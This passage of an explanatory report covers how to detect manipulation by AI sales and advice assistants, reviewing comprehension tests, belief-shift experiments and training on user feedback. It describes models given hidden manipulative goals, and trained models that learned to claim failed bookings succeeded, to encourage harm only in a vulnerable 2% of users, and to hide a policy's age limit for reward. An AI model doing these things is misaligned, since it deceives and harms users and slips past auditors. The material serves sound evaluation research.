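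| Overestimates it | $19 → $23 | $2 → $6 |

The average gap grows from $2 to $3.33, although the lesson has cured the person with the common bias.

Similarly, a sales assistant might explain a plan accurately, which improves quiz scores, but sell it with stories about ruined kitchens. The company could then publish the scores as evidence that customers were informed, even though the explanations had little effect on their decisions to buy.

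People might think harder about larger sums than the ones in this experiment. Ambuehl and colleagues doubt that this helps much. They cite a survey in which 58% of non-faculty staff at the University of Southern California had spent less than an hour deciding how much to save for retirement and where to invest it.

The method could also separate misunderstanding from other kinds of influence in experiments with AI. In the Bayreuth experiment, someone who invested 45 units per period would always get about 3% less from Provider B than from Provider A. After the chatbot had steered her to B, a researcher could offer the choice again, showing her that one fact instead of the fees. If she switched to A, she had probably misunderstood the fees. Otherwise, the researcher would need another explanation, such as her trust in the chatbot.

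### Passing every question

A donor may be able to say exactly how a charity spends its money and still have given €50 only because the charity's chatbot told her that a particular child was counting on her. A quiz may also miss false urgency, such as a false claim that the price will rise tomorrow, unless one of the questions covers that claim.

Selective truth is a bigger problem for knowledge tests, because test writers have to guess which facts a seller might omit and can't cover them all. Refused claims and complaints are a good guide because they show which terms have surprised earlier customers, but a new product has no such history.

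Even a question about the right fact may not reveal misleading emphasis. If the assistant mentions the age limit once and then spends twenty messages on families whose insurer paid within a day, the customer can state the limit correctly and still give it far too little weight. Describing the cover plainly and asking what she would pay for it is more likely to reveal this.

How well a comprehension check detects manipulation depends on the kind of manipulation. Suppose an assistant manipulates 100 of 1,000 buyers, 40 by leaving out an important fact and 60 through fear or flattery. On a quiz based on the policy document, 75% of the 40 fail, while the 60 fail at the same 20% rate as the 900 buyers who weren't manipulated.

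| | Fail the quiz | Pass the quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated by an omission | 30 | 10 |
| Manipulated through fear or flattery | 12 | 48 |
| Not manipulated | 180 | 720 |

Of the manipulated buyers, 42% fail the quiz, compared with 20% of the others, so failing has a likelihood ratio of 42% ÷ 20% = 2.1. More than half of the manipulated buyers still pass. If the evaluator had written the quiz from the transcripts, the 40 might fail no more often than anyone else, in which case the ratio would be 1.

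### Failing and still choosing well

Most of the people who fail in this example were not manipulated, and some of them may have chosen well. A customer might buy the plan recommended by her brother, who repairs washing machines. She could fail nearly every question and still have a better plan than someone who read all the terms. In the Down's syndrome study, most of the women who acted on their attitude did not know enough to count as informed, but that does not mean someone had manipulated them.

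Relying on an adviser is sensible if the adviser is competent and on the customer's side. For customers who delegate a decision, an evaluator could replace most of the questions about the product with questions about the adviser, such as whether the customer knows who pays the adviser and whether the adviser's past advice was good. If the adviser is the shop's own assistant, the most important question may be whether the customer knows about any commission.

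### What a wrong answer establishes

If a buyer wrongly believes that the plan covers her old washing machine, the evaluator has found a definite error that bears on her decision. This is more than a regret survey usually provides, but it doesn't show where the error came from. She may have skimmed the terms, or a friend may have misinformed her.

The shop can investigate by randomly giving customers either its usual assistant or one with no instruction to sell. Suppose 70% of customers with old machines think they are covered after talking to the usual assistant, compared with 15% after talking to the other one. The usual assistant must then be causing most of these errors, and an evaluator can read the transcripts to see how. Both groups should include people who decided not to buy, since customers who discovered the age limit are likely to be among them.

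A right answer shows that the buyer was not deceived about that point when she answered, but it can't rule out deception about anything else. The timing of the question also matters, because the question can inform her. For example, asking "How old is your washing machine?" may prompt her to check the policy.

The shop can turn the question into a test by asking a random half of customers before they decide and the rest afterwards. If 30% of customers with old machines buy the plan when asked afterwards, but only 12% do when asked first, then many of the usual sales depended on customers not having thought about the question.

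### The UK's tests for crypto buyers

The UK already requires comprehension checks for some sales of high-risk investments, including cryptoassets such as bitcoin. If a consumer responds to an advertisement that offers a direct way to buy, the company may process the order only after assessing that the investment is appropriate for that person. This is meant to limit such investments to people with the knowledge and experience to understand them, particularly their risks. Companies can design their own tests, but the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how these investments are advertised, has rules and guidance to stop people passing without understanding.

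| Rule or guidance | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| Nobody may give the customer help or feedback that could affect the answers. | Coaching during the test |
| The company may name weak topics, but not the particular answers that led to a failure. | Changing only the wrong answers |
| A retake must use different questions. | Memorising the test |
| After a second failure, and every later one, the customer must wait at least 24 hours. | Rapid guessing |
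| Multiple-choice questions should have at least three plausible answers, and companies should avoid yes/no questions. | Passing by luck |

These details affect how easily someone can pass by guessing. On an eight-question test with a pass mark of five, a guesser has a 36% chance of passing if each question has two possible answers and a 9% chance if each has three. Six attempts at the three-answer test raise the chance of passing at least once to 42%, though the waiting rule would spread them over at least four days. If the company reused its questions and revealed which answers were wrong, a guesser could get every question right by the third attempt.

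The FCA's *Assessing firms’ compliance with ‘back end’ cryptoasset financial promotions rules* (2024) describes the customer tests used by a sample of crypto companies. Some tests gave the answers away because the wrong options were obviously silly, the right one was always much longer, or "all of the above" was correct every time it appeared. Some companies awarded points to customers who merely claimed to know a lot. Others used the questions to teach, so the test no longer measured what customers already understood.

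Some companies reused questions on a retake after rearranging or replacing the possible answers. Others let people retake the test indefinitely. Some systems also coached customers in a separate step, where customers had to state their finances to show what kind of investor they were. If someone entered a figure outside the permitted range, these systems displayed a message encouraging them to change it and kept no record of the original.

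Tests that drew questions at random could miss whole topics. The FCA's *Conduct of Business Sourcebook* (2024) lists 12 matters that questions about cryptoassets should cover. If a company writes five questions on each and picks 12 of the 60 at random, there is a 31% chance that the test will contain nothing about a given topic, such as the risk of losing all one's money. The FCA preferred tests that drew one question from every topic. It also praised companies that had "key" questions people had to answer correctly to pass, and those that limited the number of attempts.

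The FCA gave each company individual feedback and worked with them to correct their failures. It told the rest of the industry to study the published examples and not to judge themselves by what competitors do. But the review looked at how companies had designed their tests, not at whether customers who passed them understood the risks. The FCA's *Crypto Regime* (2026) reports that the regulator's recent consumer research shows misunderstandings of these risks "remain high". That doesn't prove the tests failed, because many of the people who misunderstand the risks may never have taken one.

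A compulsory test can keep some people from buying something they don't understand, but it is less useful for monitoring sales. Every buyer has passed, whether the company taught them well or only coached them to pass. An evaluator who wants to compare companies has to test their customers again with different questions.

### Teaching the answers

An AI assistant makes coaching easier because it can talk to every customer just before the test. If the appliance shop's assistant knows the questions, it can say "remember, five years" without explaining what that means for the customer's washing machine. She will answer the question about the age limit correctly and still expect the insurer to pay for her repair. The assistant may learn the questions even if the shop never provides them, since customers will paste them into the chat and ask for the answers.

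Explaining the age limit properly would also raise her score, so a higher score alone doesn't reveal coaching. An evaluator can check for coaching by keeping some questions secret. Suppose customers used to answer 60% of all questions correctly. After the shop updates its assistant, they answer 90% of the known questions correctly but only 62% of the secret ones on the same topics, so the assistant has mostly taught them the answers to the known questions. If they had instead answered 85% of the secret questions correctly, they would have learned something about the plan.

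Secret questions soon leak, and there are few ways to ask about an age limit. Questions about the customer's own situation stay useful for longer because the right answer varies from person to person. For example, an assistant can't teach every customer the same answer to "Would the plan pay for your washing machine?" If it works out the right answer for each customer and tells her, it has given her the information she needed.

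The shop shouldn't run the check, because it earns a commission from buyers who would fail. An independent tester can write the questions from the policy and competing offers, fix the pass mark in advance and replace questions that have leaked. The tester should test a random sample of customers on a page the shop's assistant can't read, and publish the results for each question. A customer could still ask another AI for the answers, so the tester might phone part of the sample and compare the scores.

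## Measured change in beliefs and preferences

An evaluator can measure how a conversation changed a buyer's mind by asking her to rate a statement before and after she talks to the assistant. The *belief shift* is the second rating minus the first. If she rates "This insurance plan is good value for me" at 40 out of 100 before and 65 after, her belief shift is 25 points. A comprehension check doesn't measure this change, because it only tests what she knows at one moment.

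Most experiments on AI persuasion measure how much people's beliefs change, so there is plenty of evidence about how persuasive AI systems can be. The size of the change doesn't show whether the influence was legitimate, because good teaching also changes people's minds.

### Beliefs, preferences and behaviour

A person may change her choice because she believes something new or because she wants something different. *Preference change* is a change in how much she wants something while her beliefs about it stay the same.

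Suppose an appliance shop sells a basic insurance plan for €150 and a premium plan for €180, and the only difference is that the premium plan promises next-day repairs. A customer who would pay €50 extra for next-day repairs chooses the premium plan. The shop's AI assistant could get her to switch in two ways.

| | Does she expect next-day repairs from the premium plan? | What would she pay extra for them? | Her choice |
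|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | Yes | €50 | Premium |
| The assistant tells her, correctly, that repairs take a week where she lives | No | €50 | Basic |
| The assistant makes her feel fussy for wanting fast repairs | Yes | €10 | Basic |

The new fact changes her choice, although she wants fast repairs as much as before. When the assistant embarrasses her, her beliefs about the plans stay the same but her preferences change. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to ask both what she expects from the plan and what she would pay for next-day repairs, because a single rating of how much she likes the premium plan would fall in both cases.

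*Behaviour change* is a change in what people do, such as buying, donating or signing a petition, and it doesn't always follow a change in opinion. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to get 14,779 people in the UK to support various causes and sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points, compared with conversations about non-political topics. But the approaches that changed opinions most didn't produce the most signatures. Instructing the model to give information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign.

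The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on petition signing was 0.05 across 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few data points, the researchers could have missed a fairly strong correlation. Opinions changed mainly among people who didn't yet support the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who already did. A study that measures only belief shift would miss much of an assistant's influence on people who already agree with the assistant.

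### Why researchers need a control group

People's ratings can change between two surveys even if the assistant has no influence. Researchers therefore randomly assign some participants to a control group, which might talk to an AI about recipes, and subtract its change:

Effect = (after − before, with the assistant) − (after − before, in the control group)

If ratings rise from 40 to 55 with the assistant and from 40 to 43 in the control group, the effect is 12 points. The control group's 3-point rise might be ordinary drift, for instance because a newspaper reported on the cost of repairs between the two surveys.

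Another cause is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually high or low ratings to be less extreme the next time. Suppose people rate immoral acts from 1 to 9, the average rating is 6, and two ratings of the same act have a correlation of 0.8. People who first rate an act 8 will give it an average of 6 + 0.8 × (8 − 6) = 7.6 the second time, even if nothing persuaded them.

A control group removes this effect only if its ratings start out equally extreme. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate immoral acts on such a scale and discuss some of them with a chatbot. The chatbot argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5, so it always pushed people in the direction extreme ratings tend to move anyway. Among the 47 who completed the follow-up, ratings of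 the acts where it had urged leniency fell from 7.48 to 6.98.

Participants' ratings of acts did not change on average after they talked to a neutral chatbot. But that average combined high and low ratings, so a fall in the high ratings could have hidden a rise in the low ones. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out regression to the mean. They could have avoided the problem by randomly choosing which side the chatbot argued for.

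Control groups help less with *demand effects*, which occur when people give the answers they think the researchers want. Someone who rates a statement, hears ten minutes of arguments for it, then rates it again can easily guess what the researchers hope to see. A control participant who talked about recipes gets no such hint. Researchers can make the purpose less obvious with unrelated questions, or offer a choice that costs the participant real money.

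### Manipulative language and its effects

Measuring beliefs takes time and participants, so an evaluator might prefer to count the manipulative remarks in a transcript. In March 2026, Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al.), which compared the two measures. The study tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

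Participants gave a rating from 0 to 100 on a public policy, on how to divide money between a safe fund and a risky one, or on which of two invented food supplements they preferred. About a third then talked to a version of the model with a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Another third talked to a version that also had a covert goal, but its instructions included no such tactics and prohibited deception. The rest read static cards with one-sided arguments. Everyone then gave a second rating.

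In the policy conversations, another language model detected manipulative cues in 30.3% of replies from the version told to use them and in 8.8% of replies from the other version. This difference did not produce a matching difference in what people believed.

| Topic | Strengthening a belief people already leaned towards | Reversing a belief |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions beat the cards, with no significant difference between them | Both versions beat the cards, with no significant difference between them |
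| Finance | The version told to manipulate did best, followed by the other version and then the cards | Both versions beat the cards, with no significant difference between them |
| Health | The version not told to manipulate did worse than the cards | The version told to manipulate beat both the other version and the cards |

The cards were biased too, so these results show how the model compares with one-sided text, not with honest advice or no advice. If the model and the cards had equal effects, both may have changed people's beliefs or preferences a lot. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the cards' unusual persuasiveness in health may partly explain the weaker results there.

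People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them where it disparaged others or encouraged distrust of their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear mainly when someone was already resisting.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, found a similar gap between language and effect. In the study, which introduced the PUPPET framework and dataset, 1,035 people asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for everyday advice. For some participants, the model had a harmful hidden objective, such as getting a person who asked "Should I start investing?" to put more money into risky investments. For others, it had a hidden objective meant to benefit them, or no hidden objective.

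The researchers analyzed the conversations using nine measures from earlier work on detecting manipulative or persuasive language. Eight had no significant correlation with how far people's beliefs moved. The exception, a rating of overall persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14.

Beliefs moved by about 16 points on average, but this figure counts movement in either direction, unlike the 15-point shift towards the promoted belief in the DISARM experiment. Random error alone can produce a large average. If each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, two ratings of an unchanged opinion will differ by about 11 points on average. The direction of change is better evidence of influence. A harmful objective roughly doubled the odds that a participant moved towards the harmful belief.

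An evaluator who only reads transcripts may worry about tactics that persuade nobody and miss subtle steering that works. Measuring users' beliefs can show whether they changed, but not what the assistant did to change them.

### When honest advice moves people just as much

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025) compared two manipulative AI advisers with a neutral one that was meant to help. Each of the 233 participants talked to one of the advisers about hypothetical decisions involving money or emotional problems. Each decision had one option that the researchers considered best and three that they considered harmful. Both manipulative advisers had a hidden objective, and one also had a list of psychological tactics. The table shows how often participants switched options.

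| Adviser | Money: to a harmful option | Money: to the best option | Emotional: to a harmful option | Emotional: to the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden objective | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden objective and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

In the decisions about money, people switched 60% of the time after talking to the neutral adviser and 67% of the time after talking to the adviser with only a hidden objective. If an evaluator treated any switch as a sign of manipulation, the likelihood ratio would be 67% ÷ 60%, or about 1.1, which is almost useless. A switch to a harmful option has a ratio of 61.4% ÷ 28.3%, or about 2.2. The paper's abstract gives different figures for these harmful switches, 62.3% and 35.8%, which would lower the ratio to about 1.7. With either set of figures, the direction in which people switched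 is much more informative than whether they switched.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave people a £1 bonus and had either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser try to persuade them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with a control group that chatted about a non-political topic, people gave 21.3p more after talking to Claude and 6.6p more after talking to a fundraiser. With 2,888 participants and real donations, the experiment is strong evidence that Claude changed behaviour, but the size of the donations doesn't show whether Claude informed people or manipulated them.

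This result isn't evidence that Claude manipulated anyone. The researchers had told Claude to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, and a donor could reasonably find such facts convincing. A fundraiser who explained the charity's work badly would have raised less money, but the donors wouldn't have been better informed.

Three experiments on political opinions in the same paper suggest that AI models persuade people largely by giving them more information. The models wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for elite debaters. Models limited to human length and speed were no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against them. But inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect lying when a larger share of the claims was wrong. A large shift in belief may therefore result from accurate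 information or from many false claims.

### Comparing with a neutral adviser

An evaluator can measure how much honest advice changes people's minds and subtract that from the change an assistant produces. Suppose customers are randomly assigned to either an appliance shop's usual assistant or one that explains the shop's plan without trying to sell it. Ratings of the plan rise by 25 points with the usual assistant and by 10 with the other. The remaining 15 points come from something other than the useful information that both assistants provide.

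Sabour and colleagues used a neutral adviser for comparison, which makes their results more relevant to manipulation than a comparison with an unrelated chat would. But they had no group without an adviser, so we can't tell whether the neutral adviser caused some of the harmful switches that followed its conversations or whether those people would have changed their minds anyway.

Making an adviser neutral is also hard. In Zac and Gal's clothing experiment, ordinary ChatGPT was not told to sell, but its users still spent more than people who used a search engine. If the shop's neutral assistant has the same tendency, subtracting its effect will hide part of the problem. The evaluator can reduce this risk by using several neutral assistants built on different models and checking whether they lead to similar ratings.

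The comparison fails when manipulation and honest advice push people the same way. An honest assistant might raise a customer's rating from 40 to 70 by explaining the cost of repairs, and a dishonest one might raise it just as much by falsely claiming that the price will rise at midnight, so the difference between them would be zero.

### Movement towards the truth

An evaluator can instead check whether people's beliefs become more accurate. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a customer's washing machine will break down this year. An honest assistant raises one customer's estimate from 5% to 20%, and a manipulative one frightens another customer into raising hers from 20% to 35%. Both estimates rise by 15 points, but the first customer's is now accurate, while the second's is 15 points too high.

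This check is valuable because a more persuasive model can be less accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in the UK and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. But the instructions and training methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A company that chose the assistant with the largest effect on beliefs might well choose one that misinforms more people.

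Many of the beliefs researchers measure, such as how someone rates a policy on nuclear disarmament, have no correct value. Even practical advice involves judgement. In the emotional scenarios, Sabour and colleagues classed venting one's feelings as a harmful option, but some participants may have had good reasons to prefer it. In such cases, the evaluator measures whether people moved towards the researchers' opinion.

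An evaluator can sometimes check a narrower belief that has a correct value. Whether insurance is worth €180 depends on what the customer wants, but the age limit and the typical repair cost are facts. If she rates the insurance more highly while becoming less accurate about both facts, the assistant has probably misled her. If she becomes more accurate, the evaluator still has to read the transcript, because an assistant can lead someone to a true belief with an invented statistic.

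### Whether the change lasts

It is tempting to think that manipulation wears off while good reasons stay with people. Several experiments have asked participants again later.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recontacted people one month after GPT-4o had tried to change their political opinions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did so after five to ten months, and gave people from the donation experiment another £1 bonus after about four and a half months. Teng and colleagues asked about immoral acts again after two weeks. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), an experiment with 400 participants, tested conversations intended to make people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. It also used a two-week interval.

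| What the AI did | Time until the follow-up | How much of the effect remained |
|---|---|---|
| Argued for a political position (GPT-4o) | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Argued for a political position (several models) | Five to ten months | About 14% |
| Asked for a donation | About four and a half months | None that the researchers could detect |
| Argued for stricter or more lenient moral judgements | Two weeks | All of it |
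| Encouraged people to reflect on their own fallibility | Two weeks | All of it |

In the longest follow-up, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had not registered this analysis in advance. Just over two thirds of the participants answered again, and the researchers found no sign that people who had talked to an AI were more or less likely to return than those who had talked to a human.

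These results do reduce the concern about demand effects. As Hackenburg and colleagues argue, people are unlikely to still be giving the answers they think researchers want many months after the conversation. A shift that lasts that long is therefore good evidence that an assistant really changed someone's opinion.

The persistence of a change in a user's views is poor evidence that the assistant changed them legitimately. The chatbot in the moral study did not choose its side on the merits of the case, but its effects lasted two weeks in both directions, as did those of the apparently benign conversations about humility. Ratings in the moral study after two weeks did not differ significantly from those just after the conversation, although its abstract describes the effect as growing stronger.

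A change can last because the person has a sound reason for it and can find that reason again. A customer who learns about the age limit can look it up in the policy a year later. But the man who feared another flood may keep his new opinion just as long if the assistant changed the standard he uses to judge his purchase.

A change that fades is just as ambiguous, because the effects of both accurate information and manipulation can be short-lived. People forget accurate figures about repair costs. A false deadline may also stop influencing a customer by the next morning, but she has already paid her €180. A company can therefore profit from a belief that lasts only until the purchase. Similarly, the donation experiment had no detectable effect on people's later generosity, although the charity received more money at the time.

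### Keeping the measured shift small

A company that wants to report little influence can start influencing people before it takes the first rating. Suppose a customer would rate the plan at 40. The assistant opens with a story about a ruined kitchen, which raises her rating to 55, and only then asks for it. If the rest of the conversation raises it to 65, the company records a shift of 10 points instead of 25.

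To capture the assistant's full effect, an evaluator can take the first rating before the customer has any contact with it. She can also randomly assign customers to the assistant or a control group before the conversation and compare only their final ratings. If the control group averages 40 and the assistant's group averages 65, the comparison shows the full 25-point effect. It won't reveal the effect of an advertising campaign that reached both groups beforehand, unless the company also randomizes who sees the campaign.

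An assistant can also change what someone pays attention to without changing her answer to the question. Suppose a customer rates the plan 3 out of 10 for its price and 8 out of 10 for peace of mind, and buys if her weighted average is at least 5. If price counts for 70% of her decision, the result is:

0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 8 = 4.5

She doesn't buy. If the assistant talks so much about floods that price counts for only 30%, the result is:

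0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.5

She now buys the plan, although neither of her ratings has changed. In the experiments on political action, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found that all eight strategies raised the share of people who signed a petition by at least 16 percentage points, although some hardly changed support for it. These results suggest that a company could find ways to change what customers buy without changing their ratings by testing several approaches. An evaluator should measure purchases as well as beliefs, and ask customers before and after the conversation what matters most to them.

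Finally, a company can spread the influence over many conversations. If an assistant moves people by one point in each of 30 conversations, the total is 30 points, but each separate shift looks like noise. In the PUPPET study, belief shifts had a standard deviation of about 22 points. With 80% power and a 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group to detect a one-point effect is:

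*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 22² ÷ 1² ≈ 7,600

An evaluator would need only about nine people per group to detect the full 30 points, assuming that opinions vary no more over the longer period. She should therefore keep the rating from before the first conversation as the baseline, instead of resetting it before each conversation, and follow a control group over the same period.

Few studies have data of this kind. *Talk2AI* (2026) presents a dataset of conversations in which people discussed one topic, such as climate change or health misinformation, with the same AI model over four weeks. It criticises earlier research for often measuring opinion change only once, straight after a single conversation. A single measurement can't show whether small shifts add up, fade between conversations or stop once a person has heard all the arguments.

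## What happens when a signal becomes a training reward

An appliance shop that records customers' regret and refunds can use the figures to check its AI assistant, or it can train the assistant to improve them. If the shop only checks the figures, they don't affect the assistant's behaviour until a manager decides to change something. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces many replies, software gives each one a score called the *reward*, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. If recorded regret lowers the reward, training favours any reply that reduces recorded regret, including replies that only keep the regret from being recorded.

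### A reward that pays for hiding a defect

Suppose the shop counts €40 for each insurance plan the assistant sells, and subtracts €200 for each buyer who asks for a refund or reports regret within 60 days:

Reward = 40 × sales − 200 × recorded refunds and regrets

This seems to protect customers, since one unhappy buyer cancels out five sales. The figures below are invented and cover 100 customers whose washing machines are too old for the plan.

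| What the assistant does | Buyers | Buyers who wrongly think the machine is covered | Recorded refunds and regrets | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the age limit | 20 | 0 | 1 | 600 |
| Leaves it out | 60 | 40 | 6 | 1,200 |
| Leaves it out and reassures buyers who have doubts | 60 | 40 | 2 | 2,000 |

Hiding the age limit gets a higher reward than explaining it, because few machines break down within 60 days. Reassuring customers who have doubts gets an even higher one. If the assistant ever tries these tactics, training will favour them, even if nobody at the shop wants that.

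A larger penalty per complaint doesn't solve the problem. Leaving out the limit adds €1,600 from 40 extra sales but causes 5 extra complaints, so explaining the limit scores higher only if the penalty exceeds €320. If the assistant leaves out the limit and also reassures customers, there is only one extra complaint, so the penalty must exceed €1,600. At that level the rewards for all three approaches are negative, and the assistant would score best by refusing to sell to these customers. If reassurance prevented one more complaint, no penalty would be large enough to make explaining score higher.

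### Learning which users to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when users' approval is the reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already behaved safely in most of their tests, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. After each round of conversations, they trained the model towards replies that got a thumbs up and away from those that got a thumbs down, then repeated the process with the updated model.

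In one setting, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and users couldn't see the error. They tended to give a thumbs down when the model admitted the failure. Within a few rounds, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.

In another setting, users of a therapy chatbot described urges, such as to use drugs or commit violence, and the researchers had only some of them approve of harmful encouragement. Even when these users made up just 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage them while still giving the others appropriate advice. It used background details in the conversation to tell the two groups apart, and the result held even when those details didn't describe anyone as gullible.

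Such targeting is hard to find. If 2% of users were vulnerable, an auditor who read 100 random transcripts would have a 13% chance of seeing none of them. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one that had learned to target that 2%.

The researchers tried adding conventional safety examples to the training data. This improved scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. They also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from travelling instead. Similarly, filtering false statements out of the appliance shop's training data could leave an assistant that misleads by omission.

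All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected manipulation to be rewarded. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn in training to exploit bad feedback from a small minority of users, but it doesn't show how many real users give such feedback. Risky Claude conversations received above-average approval, which suggests that some do.

Later work rewarded sales instead of approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write pitches for electronics sold on Amazon. Simulated customers chose between pairs of pitches, and the researchers trained each model on the winners. In one version of the training, the models also learned to predict what the customers thought of each pitch.

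With that version, Meta's Llama model beat the untrained model in about 56% of contests, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. Human participants also preferred the trained model's pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons. Alibaba's Qwen model sold hardly any more after training on the winners alone, but its misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91% to 1.43%.

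The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% increase in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of the training. The version with the 6.3% gain increased Llama's misrepresentation by only 5.7%. Misrepresentation rose in all four sales comparisons, but never by more than about half a percentage point, so this is much weaker evidence of harm than the booking experiment. The customers never found out what the products were really like, so their choices couldn't penalize false claims.

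### Rating the outcome

A natural remedy is to delay the rating until the customer knows what she bought. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, did this without waiting for real consequences, by simulating them:

1. The assistant answers a simulated customer's questions about three products. It can see all their features, and she can't.
2. She buys one of them or none.
3. A language model simulates what happens next, for example that her new television lacks the 8K resolution she wanted.
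4. She compares two such experiences, knowing how each turned out, and picks the better one.
5. The researchers train the assistant on 10,000 of these comparisons.

For comparison, they trained another assistant without the third step, so the customer judged it right after the conversation. They scored each decision separately from the ratings. Buying a product without the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when the cheapest suitable option cost $1,000 scored 0.67.

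The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B with one of the training methods. Ratings run from −1 to 1.

| When the customer gave feedback in training | Average rating | Average decision score |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a larger model simulated the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After the assistant's own model simulated the outcome | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The assistant trained on immediate feedback got almost perfect ratings while steering customers towards products they couldn't use, so a company that saw only the ratings would have chosen it.

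The researchers then tested two assistants built on Llama-3-8B with 200 people. Each participant received a shopping requirement, asked about the products and decided whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, rated the assistant again and chose whether to return the product. The researchers used the return decision to measure regret.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated outcomes |
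|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Decision score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Ratings given before the outcome did not distinguish the two assistants. The evidence is strong for simulated outcomes where a product either has a feature or doesn't and buyers are certain to find out. But the researchers gave participants their shopping requirements, and the assistants' replies were written in advance. People who bought nothing received no new information, so an assistant that talked someone out of a suitable product could keep its good rating.

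### When the simulation misses the defect

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator can be inaccurate as long as its errors don't depend on what the assistant told the customer. The assistant then gains nothing by raising the customer's hopes, because the simulated product won't improve to match them. The results with the weaker simulator support this, since the decision score fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

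But an error can be independent of the conversation and still favour deception. Suppose the simulator omits the insurance plan's age limit. Whenever an old washing machine breaks down in the simulation, the insurer pays, and the customer rates the assistant highly. Training would reward the assistant for not mentioning the limit. The weaker simulator was less accurate in general, so it didn't test what happens when a simulator always misses the same defect.

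How far ahead the simulation looks matters too. At the 2% monthly breakdown rate used earlier, about 4% of customers with old machines would discover the limit in a 60-day simulation, and more than a fifth in one lasting a year. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after *N* steps changes the difference in value between two assistants by at most:

γ^(*N*+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) ÷ (1 − γ)

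Here γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before it, and the rewards are the highest and lowest possible in one step. With monthly steps and γ = 0.9, the limit is 8.1 times the range of monthly rewards if the simulation runs for one month, and about 2.5 times if it runs for twelve. The limit covers only what happens after the simulation ends, so it doesn't account for errors within the simulation.

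Simulation does have an advantage over waiting for real complaints, because the developers can make every old machine break down. All 40 deceived buyers would then discover the age limit, whereas most real ones never would. But this only works if someone knows that the limit matters. A simulated breakdown also wouldn't help the man who feared another flood, because his plan works exactly as he expects.

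### Whose preferences count

The assistant may also have changed what the man wants, in which case it partly caused his later satisfaction. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this problem formally. In a standard model of step-by-step decisions, one fixed function scores every action, and the best plan has the highest total score. In the paper's model, the person has a cognitive state θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own scoring function *R*θ, and the system's actions can change θ.

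In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user named Bob. He scores the first one −100, but seeing it makes him a believer, and he scores each later one +100. If the system's reward is the score Bob gives at each step, converting him produces a positive total reward from the third step onwards.

The insurance case can have the same structure. Suppose the assistant can remind a customer about floods once a month. A reminder leaves him afraid the next month, and silence leaves him calm. He scores a reminder −10 when he is calm and +10 when he is afraid, and always scores silence 0. The table gives the total for three monthly reminders.

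| Whose preferences judge the reminders | Customer who starts calm | Customer who starts afraid |
|---|---|---|
| His own at the start | −30 | +30 |
| His own each month | +10 | +30 |
| His own at the end | +30 | +30 |
| Those he would have had without reminders | −30 | −10 |

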